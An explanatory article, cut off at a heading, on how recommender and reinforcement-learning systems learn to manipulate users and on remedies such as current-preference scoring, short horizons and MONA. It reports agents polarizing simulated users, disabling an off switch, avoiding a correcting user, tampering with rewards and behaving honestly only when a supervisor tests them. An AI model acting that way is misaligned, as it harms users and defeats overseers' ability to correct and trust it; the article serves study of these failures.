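# Reducing learned manipulation in simulated environments: how well five training interventions work and what they cost

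## What is learned manipulation, and how can a simulation test a remedy for it?

Learned manipulation is behaviour that a machine-learning system picks up in training, without anyone programming it, and that raises the system's score by changing the people or the feedback that produce the score. The usual example is a recommender system, the software that decides which videos, posts or articles a person sees next on a platform such as YouTube. Its operator normally scores it by engagement, such as clicks. The system can get more clicks from a group of users either by predicting better what they like or by turning them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. A click counts the same either way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, regard changing the users as a form of cheating, because the system has altered the task instead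 of solving it.

The same worry applies to chat assistants, which learn from human ratings of their answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that an assistant can also win a good rating by flattering, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Recommenders are a simpler case because their score is just a count.

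### How a recommender learns from clicks

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes this process on a media platform. The *state* is the information available when the system chooses, typically a record of recent behaviour, such as how many items in each category the user clicked over the last hour, six hours and day. The *action* is the item or bundle of items the system shows next. The *reward* is the score for that step, for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The state then updates and the cycle repeats. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state.

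The last factor is the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards. With a horizon of one, only the immediate click counts (researchers call such a system myopic). With a horizon of thirty, a recommendation that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it makes the next twenty-nine more successful. Platforms are attracted to reinforcement learning because it can take these later effects into account, but this is also how a system can learn to change users' preferences without anyone designing it to. If earlier recommendations affect later clicks, for whatever reason, the system will learn to use that effect through trial and error.

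Some preferences also lead to more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The platform may have more content that suits those preferences, and a strong taste for one kind of item may produce more engagement than a mild interest in several. So a system with a long horizon can increase engagement by shifting users towards the preferences that produce more of it.

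### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues (2024) reduce this to one user, Bob, who has two states of mind. He dislikes conspiracy theories in his natural state, but in his influenced state he is a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which keeps him in the natural state or returns him to it.

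An appendix to the paper gives the payoffs for a mathematically identical story. In his natural state, Bob rates inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. In his influenced state, he rates inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Suppose the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction, scoring each step by the ratings he holds at that step. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy video scores −100 and every later one scores 100.

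| Steps | Conspiracy content every time, scored as felt | Inaction every time, scored as felt | Conspiracy content every time, scored by Bob's original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |

Over one or two steps, the system earns more by leaving Bob alone. Over three, it earns 100 by showing him the videos at every step and 30 by doing nothing, and no mixture of the two actions beats 100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure earns 100*H* − 200 and inaction earns 10*H*, so the gap keeps widening. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and would score the three videos at −300, so the system's whole gain comes from changing the preferences Bob uses to score them.

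Carroll and colleagues argue that even if these numbers are right, they show that Bob is better off on balance, and that the system has done its job, only if satisfaction at different times can be added up and a 100 from the converted Bob measures the same thing as a −100 from the original one. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting the original Bob give a lower score the longer the influence would last doesn't solve the problem, because the converted Bob could raise his own score in response, and so on without end.

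In the appendix, these numbers come from a story about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired, but rates further nudges at 100 once she is up and energized. The arithmetic is the same, yet many people would side with the trainer here, though others would call it paternalistic. So the payoffs cannot determine whether a change counts as manipulation. Someone has to decide which changes the system should not cause, and in experiments on remedies the researcher makes that decision.

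### A recommender that learned to polarize

Bob is a thought experiment with payoffs chosen to make a point. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a strategy unprompted.

The simulated recommender makes thirty recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user is defined by three numbers, the chances of clicking an item from each source. The "strong left" user starts at 40 per cent for left-wing items and 10 per cent for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 30, 25 and 10 per cent for left-wing, centrist and right-wing items, the centrist starts at 20, 40 and 20, and two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones. Left-wing users change only when they see a right-wing item, which multiplies their chance of clicking left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to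 a ceiling of 75 per cent. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way, and centrists do not change. This rule is a crude version of a finding from social media research that heavy exposure to the other side's content can harden people's views.

The system never receives these percentages. Its state is six counts: how many items it has shown from each source, and how many of each the user has clicked. Its reward is 1 per click, discounted slightly over time, so a click on the last step is worth about 97 per cent of one on the first. Each training episode used one of the five users, chosen at random.

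Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates, for each state and action, the total reward to expect from then on. They chose the plain version over the neural-network version that industry prefers because plain Q-learning provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a decent, harmless policy, leaving it unclear whether a higher-reward harmful one existed.

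They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user and recorded how often it chose each source at each step. With left-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist items for about the first quarter of the episode, and the clicks revealed which type of user it had. In the second quarter it switched mostly to right-wing items, which these users clicked about one time in ten. In the second half it showed left-wing items to the users, who were by then more firmly left-wing than at the start. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped.

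A rough calculation shows why the detour produces more clicks. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing items at a 40 per cent click rate would yield 12 clicks. If, say, eight right-wing items were enough to push that rate to its ceiling of 75 per cent, they would yield 0.8 clicks themselves and the remaining 22 steps would yield 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The centrist is a kind of control. The system had no way to change this user, and it showed content the user already liked. If the early run of opposing content had been an accident of training, it would probably have appeared with the centrist too. The same phases also appeared with four users who were not part of the system's training, and repeated retraining produced much the same policy.

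A crude comparison policy, which recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best, collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as an extra reason for concern, because training produced the harmful policy even though policies without deliberate polarization were available at nearly the same reward. But it also suggests that a remedy in this environment should reduce clicks very little. Because the researchers built the polarization rule into the simulation, the experiment shows that the system learned to exploit that rule, which is a narrower finding than that recommenders polarize people.

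### Influence, incentive and pursuit

The example and the experiment involve several claims that are easy to run together.

A system *influences* its users if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it. Carroll and colleagues define this precisely by comparing the probability of each possible sequence of preferences under the real policy with its probability under a policy that never does anything, and they count any difference as influence. This definition is easy to meet. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), even a recommender that chose at random shifted its users' tastes, because they came to like whatever they saw.

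An *incentive* to influence exists when the influence would raise the score that training optimizes. It depends on the score and the environment, not on whether a learner finds it. The system can influence Bob from the first step, but it has no incentive to do so unless the horizon is extended from two to three.

*Pursuit* means that a trained system acts on an incentive. A system that showed Bob one conspiracy video, lost 100 and never showed him another would have the incentive but not pursue it. Krueger and colleagues list other reasons a system may not pursue an incentive: too little capacity, too little training, chance, or another incentive that offers more reward. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not pursue it at better than chance rates however long it trained. The usual cause is an algorithm that never connects an action with its later effects on people. Hiding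 an incentive can be a good safety measure, but it is brittle, because a seemingly innocent change to the training method may lead the learner to pursue the incentive.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret, because a recommender that doesn't change its users may have no incentive to, or may not have found a way yet. Krueger and colleagues therefore build extremely simple environments, in which any learner that can respond to an incentive can be expected to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a direct definition of when a recommender is exploiting its influence on users. They compare the policy that training produced with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Under their definition, the system is exploiting its influence if the two policies recommend different things in any state.

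### Reading incentives off a diagram

Experiments can show whether an agent pursues an incentive, but one can often work out beforehand whether the incentive is possible by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of an agent's decisions, its rewards and the variables that connect them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes a diagram for a recommender. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, since people click on things they like. It also affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks.

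Their rule is that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its reward. The user's opinions after reading the posts lie on such a path. The user's earlier opinions also strongly affect clicks, and a system that could set them would gain reward, but no path from the decision leads to them. Cutting the path between the decision and the later opinions, or between those opinions and the reward, removes the incentive to control them.

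The rule rests on a formal definition of an incentive. Suppose that one variable, and nothing else, responded as though the agent had made some other decision. There is an incentive on that variable if the expected reward would then be different under every policy that is optimal for the agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that without a path there is no such incentive, whatever the numbers. They also prove that when there is a path, at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram produces the incentive, though the numbers in a given case may not.

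The harmful path is hard to cut on a real platform because the system's records don't include the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. One is interested in politics, and the other has friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but they will react quite differently to an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for what the user really cares about. The harmful path runs from a recommendation to those interests, then to later clicks, and then to reward. A designer cannot delete either arrow by reorganizing the records, because content does change people, and a recommender that learned nothing from their clicks would be useless. But a designer can change how training computes the score, or which consequences of an action the system learns from.

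Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. The designer must know what affects what, and the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. They also leave out side effects. If every optimal policy happens to change users in a way that contributes nothing to the reward, there is no incentive under the rule. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts an incentive to influence whenever all the optimal policies change how preferences develop, even by accident. They give the example of a system rewarded only for acting randomly. It gains nothing from changing people, but its random actions may change them anyway. A remedy that cuts the path completely can therefore pass by the first definition and fail by the second, so researchers have to measure what happens to the users.

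### What a test has to measure

That measurement is very hard to get with real users, because nobody can observe a person's true preferences, let alone what they would have been if the person had never opened the app. In a simulation, the researchers write the preferences themselves. They can read them at every step, run the same users again under another policy or none, and switch off the rule by which recommendations change people, which is what the definition of pursuit in Kasirzadeh and Evans requires. Simulation also avoids an ethical problem, since a trial that let a recommender learn to manipulate real people would have to manipulate some of them. The drawback is that simulated users behave only as someone has assumed real users do.

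Testing a remedy in simulation requires measuring both manipulation and task performance. Manipulation can be measured by, for example, how far users' preferences move from where they started, or from an estimate of how they would have developed without the system's influence. Measures of task performance include clicks and prediction accuracy. Both kinds of measure are needed because a recommender that shows users nothing would avoid manipulating them but fail at its task. Conversely, Carroll and colleagues observed in a 2022 study that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well if the user stayed engaged.

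A remedy can lower the system's performance score while improving the outcome for the user. Over three steps, keeping the conspiracy videos away from Bob cuts the system's score by 70 per cent, from 100 to 30, but improves the outcome by his original preferences from −300 to 30. Part of the apparent loss in performance is therefore the loss of clicks gained through manipulation, which means something different from a loss of clicks caused by worse predictions.

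Five interventions try to bring the first number down without ruining the second:

- Scoring by current preferences means judging the future results of an action by the preferences that people hold when the system chooses it, so that changing those preferences earns nothing extra.
- Context swapping moves several learners around between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner which changes one group of users is elsewhere when the benefit arrives.
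- Decoupled approval asks an overseer to rate a different action from the one the system took, so that the action taken cannot improve its own rating by interfering with the feedback.
- Path-specific objectives count only the part of the reward that does not come through a protected variable, such as a user's political views.
- Penalties on estimated preference shifts use a model to predict how a recommender would change its users, and take points off when the predicted change strays from one that the designers consider safe.

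## What happens when a system is scored by the preferences users hold now?

In the conspiracy example, converting Bob raises the system's score only because the ratings he gives after his conversion count towards it. The simplest remedy is not to count those ratings. A designer can exclude them in more than one way, and the method determines what happens to users who later change their minds.

The user's preferences at step *t* are θₜ, and R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) is the score that someone with preferences θ would give action aₜ in state sₜ. The interaction runs from step 0 to step *H* − 1.

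- Under real-time scoring, the preferences the user holds at each step determine the score for that step. The system maximizes Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.
- Under current-preference scoring, the preferences the user holds when the system makes a decision determine the score for every step still to come. At step *k*, the system maximizes Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₖ), summed from *t* = *k* to *H* − 1.
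- Under initial-preference scoring, the preferences the user started with determine the score for every step. The system maximizes Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

Carroll and colleagues point out that clicks are real-time scores, because people click on what they like at the time. Initial-preference and current-preference scoring agree about the first decision and differ only after the user's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant should refuse under initial-preference scoring and place the order under current-preference scoring. Under real-time scoring, the assistant may also learn that soothing Alice's concerns about her health earns better ratings than holding her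 to the diet, and so help to bring about her change of mind.

### Planning with the present reward function

Current-preference scoring comes from work on a related problem. A reinforcement learning agent usually gets its reward from a program, the implemented reward function, which turns the state of the world into a number. If the agent can alter that program, or the feedback that trains it, it may get more reward that way than by doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents able to rewrite any part of their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimization. At each step, the agent does the following:

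1. It looks up the reward function in force now.
2. It predicts, for each policy open to it, which states of the world would follow.
3. It scores all those predicted states with the present reward function, including states it would reach after the reward function had changed.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total.
5. At the next step, it starts again with whatever reward function is then in force.

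This procedure scores the agent's entire plan with the reward function in place before the agent acts, even if the plan includes rewriting that function. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting it.

A drawback of scoring by current preferences is that the agent's objective can change from one step to the next. An agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after someone changes its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

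A *TI-considering* agent predicts that it will choose later actions according to the reward function it has at that time. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do there under each reward function it might then have, and plans the earlier steps accordingly. This gives it a reason to protect its current reward function, because a replacement would steer its later actions away from what the current one scores highly.

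A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always choose actions using its current reward function. This assumption is false whenever the reward function changes, but because the agent ignores such changes when planning, it has no reason to cause or prevent them.

Both results depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, meaning that it does not affect the world directly, only through what the agent does. If others could read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
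- It is *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not which reward function the agent has at the time.
- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it reveals nothing about how the world will behave. Otherwise an agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

The TI-ignoring agent needs only privacy and a state-based reward function, while the TI-considering agent needs all three and still has a reason to protect its current reward function.

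### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At each step its reward is

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

The intended task is to gather diamonds, so the diamond parameter should be +1 and the rock parameter −1. At the start, the reward function favours rocks instead. When the agent walks over the user's square, both parameters are set to their intended values. Each parameter also has its own square, and stepping on it flips that parameter between −1 and +1. The user stands on the agent's direct route, but the agent can go round.

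A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, whereas the intended parameters would give 0.

Under this version of the remedy, a TI-considering agent leaves the parameter squares alone, so it doesn't inflate its own score. But it keeps gathering rocks and has a reason to avoid the user, because a correction would later steer it away from rocks.

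A TI-ignoring agent also starts out planning to gather rocks. It has no reason to avoid the user's square, so it crosses it, which corrects the parameters. The agent then gathers diamonds as intended.

According to Everitt and colleagues, which version to use depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They derived all three outcomes for optimal agents, which always find the best plan, and did not measure them in training. They call tests in settings where tampering is possible an important next step.

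### What trained agents do

There is little evidence from trained agents, and most of it is indirect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained agents whose actions, rather than reward functions, could be overridden. Overriding an agent's actions is similar to changing its reward function because in both cases its later behaviour will not follow its present plan.

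They compared four learning methods. Q-learning, the method behind the polarizing recommender, estimates the value of a situation from the best action available in it. The two versions of Sarsa, a close relative, use the next action instead. The "virtual" version uses the action that the agent's policy selects, and the "empirical" version uses the action that actually happens after any override. The fourth method, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and moves towards those with a higher total reward.

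In one environment, the agent walks to a goal through a cell where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped permanently, unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Walking over it earns a small reward, but after that, a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90 per cent of the time.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
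|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

These results show the same trade-off between avoiding accidents and accepting corrections. The two methods that ignore overrides leave the off switch alone but run into the whisky, while the two that take overrides into account avoid the whisky but disable the switch. Everitt and colleagues think these results, together with some earlier theory, suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa naturally TI-considering.

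For each method, the final policies agreed across all runs, although virtual Sarsa wavered between strategies during training on the off-switch task. Langlois and Everitt attribute the wavering to a fixed learning rate. They report 15 runs and 100 million training steps in the main text but 10 runs of 10 million steps in the appendix.

A further experiment shows what can go wrong when an agent ignores overrides. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns 3 and 1. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the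 real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

Langlois and Everitt trained each method 100 times for 10 million steps, and each method reached the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Policy | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa: choose reality, exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa: choose the simulation, exploit the flaw everywhere | 0.6 |
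| Honest work in reality and simulation, for comparison | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategy: choose reality, behave honestly only in the simulation | 2.7 |

The methods that ignored the supervisor did far worse than the others. Langlois and Everitt still consider them arguably the most preferable, because their failure makes the reward function's flaw obvious, whereas the evolution strategy learned to hide it.

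These experiments show that the learning method can determine whether an agent plans around interference. They don't measure how well current-preference scoring suppresses manipulation, because none of the agents dealt with a user whose preferences it could change. Farquhar and colleagues came closer in their work on path-specific objectives, where they trained a simulated recommender with users' preferences frozen at their initial values.

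### Preference lock-in

For a user like Bob, the rules are easy to work out by hand from his ratings in each state of mind. The table gives the system's best policy under each rule when at least three steps remain. In the last column, Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and then returns to his natural state by chance.

| Scoring rule | Bob starts unpersuaded | Bob starts persuaded | Bob starts persuaded, then reverts |
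|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Keep him persuaded | Convert him again |
| Current preferences | Leave him alone | Keep him persuaded | Leave him alone |
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Keep him persuaded | Convert him again |

Both alternatives to real-time scoring protect Bob if he starts unpersuaded, but favour a steady supply of conspiracy content if he starts persuaded. Under initial-preference scoring, the system should even override his return to his natural state, because only the preferences he started with count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, which for users amounts to locking in their preferences.

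Current-preference scoring looks better in the last column, but only because Bob changed by chance. While the system keeps him persuaded, his current preferences will keep favouring the content that keeps him that way. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that retraining may not help, because the persuaded Bob, asked again what he wants, may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. A TI-considering system would also have an incentive to make Bob's reversion less likely if it could, just as the agent in the grid had an incentive to avoid the user.

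Whether lock-in does harm therefore depends on the state people are in when the system starts. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what one client wants at the outset. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot would likely encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. A platform that adopted either rule today would have a related problem, because its earlier recommendations may have helped form the preferences it started from.

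Lock-in can also involve active obstruction. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who enjoys some jobs more than others. The player gets up to one point of enjoyment for each onion put in a pot and up to one for each plate of soup delivered, and doing a job makes the player like it more. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves onions can get two more points per soup than one who loves plates.

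Real-time and initial-preference scoring can both give the robot an incentive to keep the player from freely finding out what they enjoy. Suppose the player starts out caring only about plates. Under real-time scoring, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up, starts on the onions and comes to prefer them. Under initial-preference scoring, it has an incentive to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, because a player who came to like onions would deliver fewer plates.

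In their 2022 study, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues make initial preferences one term in a penalty rather than the whole score.

### The writer's curse

A system scored by a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. Under initial-preference scoring, the assistant's best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, because that is what the original Derek wanted. The new Derek would rate his situation at −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues note that this rating could be arbitrarily low without changing the best policy.

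Real-time scoring worked badly for Bob, but it works better here because it counts Derek's later unhappiness and so favours leaving him alone. Under current-preference scoring, the assistant would start by encouraging him. Once he had come to hate the life, his new preferences would favour doing nothing, and the assistant would withdraw its support. The agent that pushed rocks in and then out again was time-inconsistent in the same way, but here a person has rearranged his life in the meantime.

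Derek's preferences change as a by-product of getting what he wanted. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is a little implausible, the system changes a man's preferences in order to get him what he originally wanted. The man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, and he then drinks two. Under his original preferences, that outcome scores 0, up from −1, so initial-preference scoring favours making him anxious. Under his new preferences, it scores −5, because he now worries more and still misses his target.

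When a system is scored by a user's earlier preferences, it no longer gains by making the user easier to please, but it can still gain by changing his preferences in ways that lead him to do what the old ones favoured.

### Do remedies for reward tampering carry over to people?

Kasirzadeh and Evans object to treating a person's preferences as an agent's reward function, as the discussion so far has done. On a media platform, they argue, the reward function is a fixed formula, such as one point per click, that the recommender does not change. The user is part of the environment, and the user's preferences help determine its next state. Changing those preferences is therefore "transition tampering", and remedies for reward tampering may not work against it.

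They also point out that in reward tampering, there is an intended reward function that the agent's actions cannot alter. In the grid, diamonds are the right goal whatever the agent does, and the user can restore the intended function. Recommendations, however, change what a person prefers, so no one has a correct version of Bob's preferences that is independent of the recommendations.

An earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper bases the objection on privacy. The recommender's state has to record how users reacted to recent recommendations, and those reactions depend on their preferences, so the preferences directly affect the state and the privacy requirement isn't met. In the 2023 version, Kasirzadeh and Evans appeal instead to the requirement that the reward function be uninformative, and reject three of the remedies on that ground. They accept that the TI-ignoring remedy might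 carry over if the system had a model of users' preferences and how they naturally drift.

Their own experiment supports part of the objection. Q-learning left the off switch alone, but it also produced the recommender that polarized its users. Both results are possible because Q-learning ignores overrides of the agent's actions but learns how the environment responds to those actions, and a recommender's users are part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky, noting that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the bottle if they had recorded the agent's intended move and treated the drunken stumbling as part of the environment. So even with a naturally TI-ignoring method, the designer has to stop using clicks as the score to protect users.

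If a designer scores future recommendations by the user's current preferences, how well the assumptions hold depends on the case.

Privacy holds for Bob because his state of mind affects only his ratings in the example, so under both alternative rules the system leaves him unpersuaded if he starts that way. Privacy fails for the man with the water target, because his target affects how much he drinks. Real users are often more like him, since a new interest changes what they search for, whom they follow and how long they stay. If the score includes any of that, the system may again gain by creating the interest. A designer can reduce this incentive by scoring only the items shown and not what the user does with them.

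The state-based assumption fails if people care about what they will want later; someone might dread becoming a conspiracy theorist, for example. Scoring a system by that person's current preferences would give it a reason to influence their later ones, though the person might welcome this. The assumption that preferences are uninformative also fails, because preferences clearly help predict what users will do next. That is a problem for a TI-considering recommender, which might provoke a change in preferences to learn from it, but a TI-ignoring recommender doesn't need the assumption.

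The objection therefore removes the guarantee that Everitt and colleagues derived, but the TI-ignoring remedy may still work with users. An arrow in a causal diagram means only that an incentive is possible. If the system scores only the items it shows, later preferences also have much less chance to affect the score.

The larger, practical obstacle is that current-preference scoring needs an estimate of what each user wants now, including how that user would rate items the system has not yet shown, whereas clicks are easy to count. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that designers can be sure a recommender will not learn to exploit its influence only if they give up planning for later effects or make the score independent of observable engagement. They think it implausible that a commercial platform would make the second change, and they do not measure what it would cost.

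## Is it enough to make the learner short-sighted?

Short-sighted training looks easier to implement than scoring by current preferences, because the designer can keep clicks as the score and cut the optimization horizon to one step. A myopic learner gains nothing by preparing users for later recommendations, because later clicks don't count. It would leave Bob alone if he hadn't already been persuaded, and the polarizing recommender would have no reason to switch to right-wing items once it had identified a user as left-wing.

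Researchers have disagreed about how much it helps to make the learner short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues argue for keeping systems myopic, but other studies describe harmful influence even at a horizon of one step. A 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon can reduce such influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

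### Three effects of the horizon

The horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible. If talking someone into a new belief takes at least ten steps, a learner with a five-step horizon cannot carry out the whole plan in training.

The length of the horizon also affects whether influencing a person increases the system's total reward. Changing a person usually reduces reward at first, and the system needs time to make up the loss. This is why converting Bob increases total reward only at a horizon of three or more.

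Some influence earns the system a high score now and a lower one later. A short horizon leaves out the later loss, so in these cases a long horizon protects the user.

These effects can combine, so that the same influence becomes optimal as the horizon lengthens and then stops being optimal. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that. The influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, and from 2 to 5 it scores less than doing nothing. It is the best policy from 6 to 15, but from 16 onwards it again scores less than doing nothing.

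### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change the user. Their theorem covers a deterministic setting with finitely many states and a user with two possible sets of preferences, the original θ and the changed θ′. The user changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

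Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, when the system follows policy π from state s and the user starts with preferences θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/*h*) × (total real-time reward over *h* steps), as *h* → ∞.

Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the user changes. The theorem applies if, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε,

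where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the user. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the optimal policies change the user.

If the system can get more reward per step from a changed user than it could ever average with an unchanged one, changing the user will yield more reward over a long enough horizon. The change takes a fixed number of steps and reduces total reward by a fixed amount. As the horizon grows, that loss shrinks towards zero when averaged over all steps, while the advantage per step remains.

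The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he reverts when the videos stop, but the gain from converting him grows with the horizon in the same way. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be in general or whether a learner would find the influencing policy, and it doesn't imply that short horizons are safe.

### Clickbait at a horizon of one

Carroll and colleagues illustrate harm from a short horizon with a recommender that chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers engagement later. The payoffs below are illustrative, chosen to give the same best policies they report. Clickbait makes the user disillusioned for the next step, and news restores trust.

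| User's state | Score for news | Score for clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2 | 3 |
| Disillusioned | 0 | −1 |

A system with a horizon of one step shows a trusting user clickbait, because clickbait earns 3 points and news earns 2. It then shows news to win back the disillusioned user and repeats the cycle, earning 15 points over ten steps. A system that looks two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 points, while clickbait followed by news earns 3. If it replans at every step, it shows only news and earns 20 points over ten steps. The longer horizon is better for both the platform and the user.

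Scoring by the user's initial preferences doesn't solve this problem. A trusting user rates clickbait at 3, so a system that applies that rating to every later step will show clickbait throughout. Like a short horizon, fixed preferences leave the user's later disillusionment out of the score.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tested longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the test succeeded. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn to make people addicted, which it couldn't learn with a one-step horizon. Whether real recommenders learn such strategies is still an open empirical question.

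### Long-term scores in a myopic system

A horizon of one doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, because the score itself may look ahead. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by their predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues describe the process as a loop:

1. A model predicts the session's total watch time for each video the system could show next.
2. The system shows the video with the highest prediction.
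3. The platform records how long the session lasted.
4. The model trains on the new records, and the loop repeats.

Each prediction depends on what the system will recommend later in the session, so retraining teaches it which videos set up successful later recommendations. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real platforms filter and reorder the results. Still, a designer who wants a myopic system has to check the time span of the score as well as the horizon of the algorithm. (An outer loop, a second training process that selects learners by their longer-term results, can also make a myopic learner far-sighted.)

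### Adding an overseer's foresight

A truly myopic learner may be bad at its task, since many useful actions bring benefits only later. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to restore foresight without restoring the incentive to plan around the score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes

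r(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the later rewards with A(*s*, *a*), an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

r(*s*, *a*) + A(*s*, *a*).

The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. In the clickbait example, an overseer might foresee that disillusionment will lose 2 points at the next step. Deducting them would lower clickbait's score from 3 to 1, below the 2 for news, so even a one-step learner would show news.

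Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with the path rule for causal influence diagrams. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now, but not by setting up high scores for later.

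### Three tests against ordinary training

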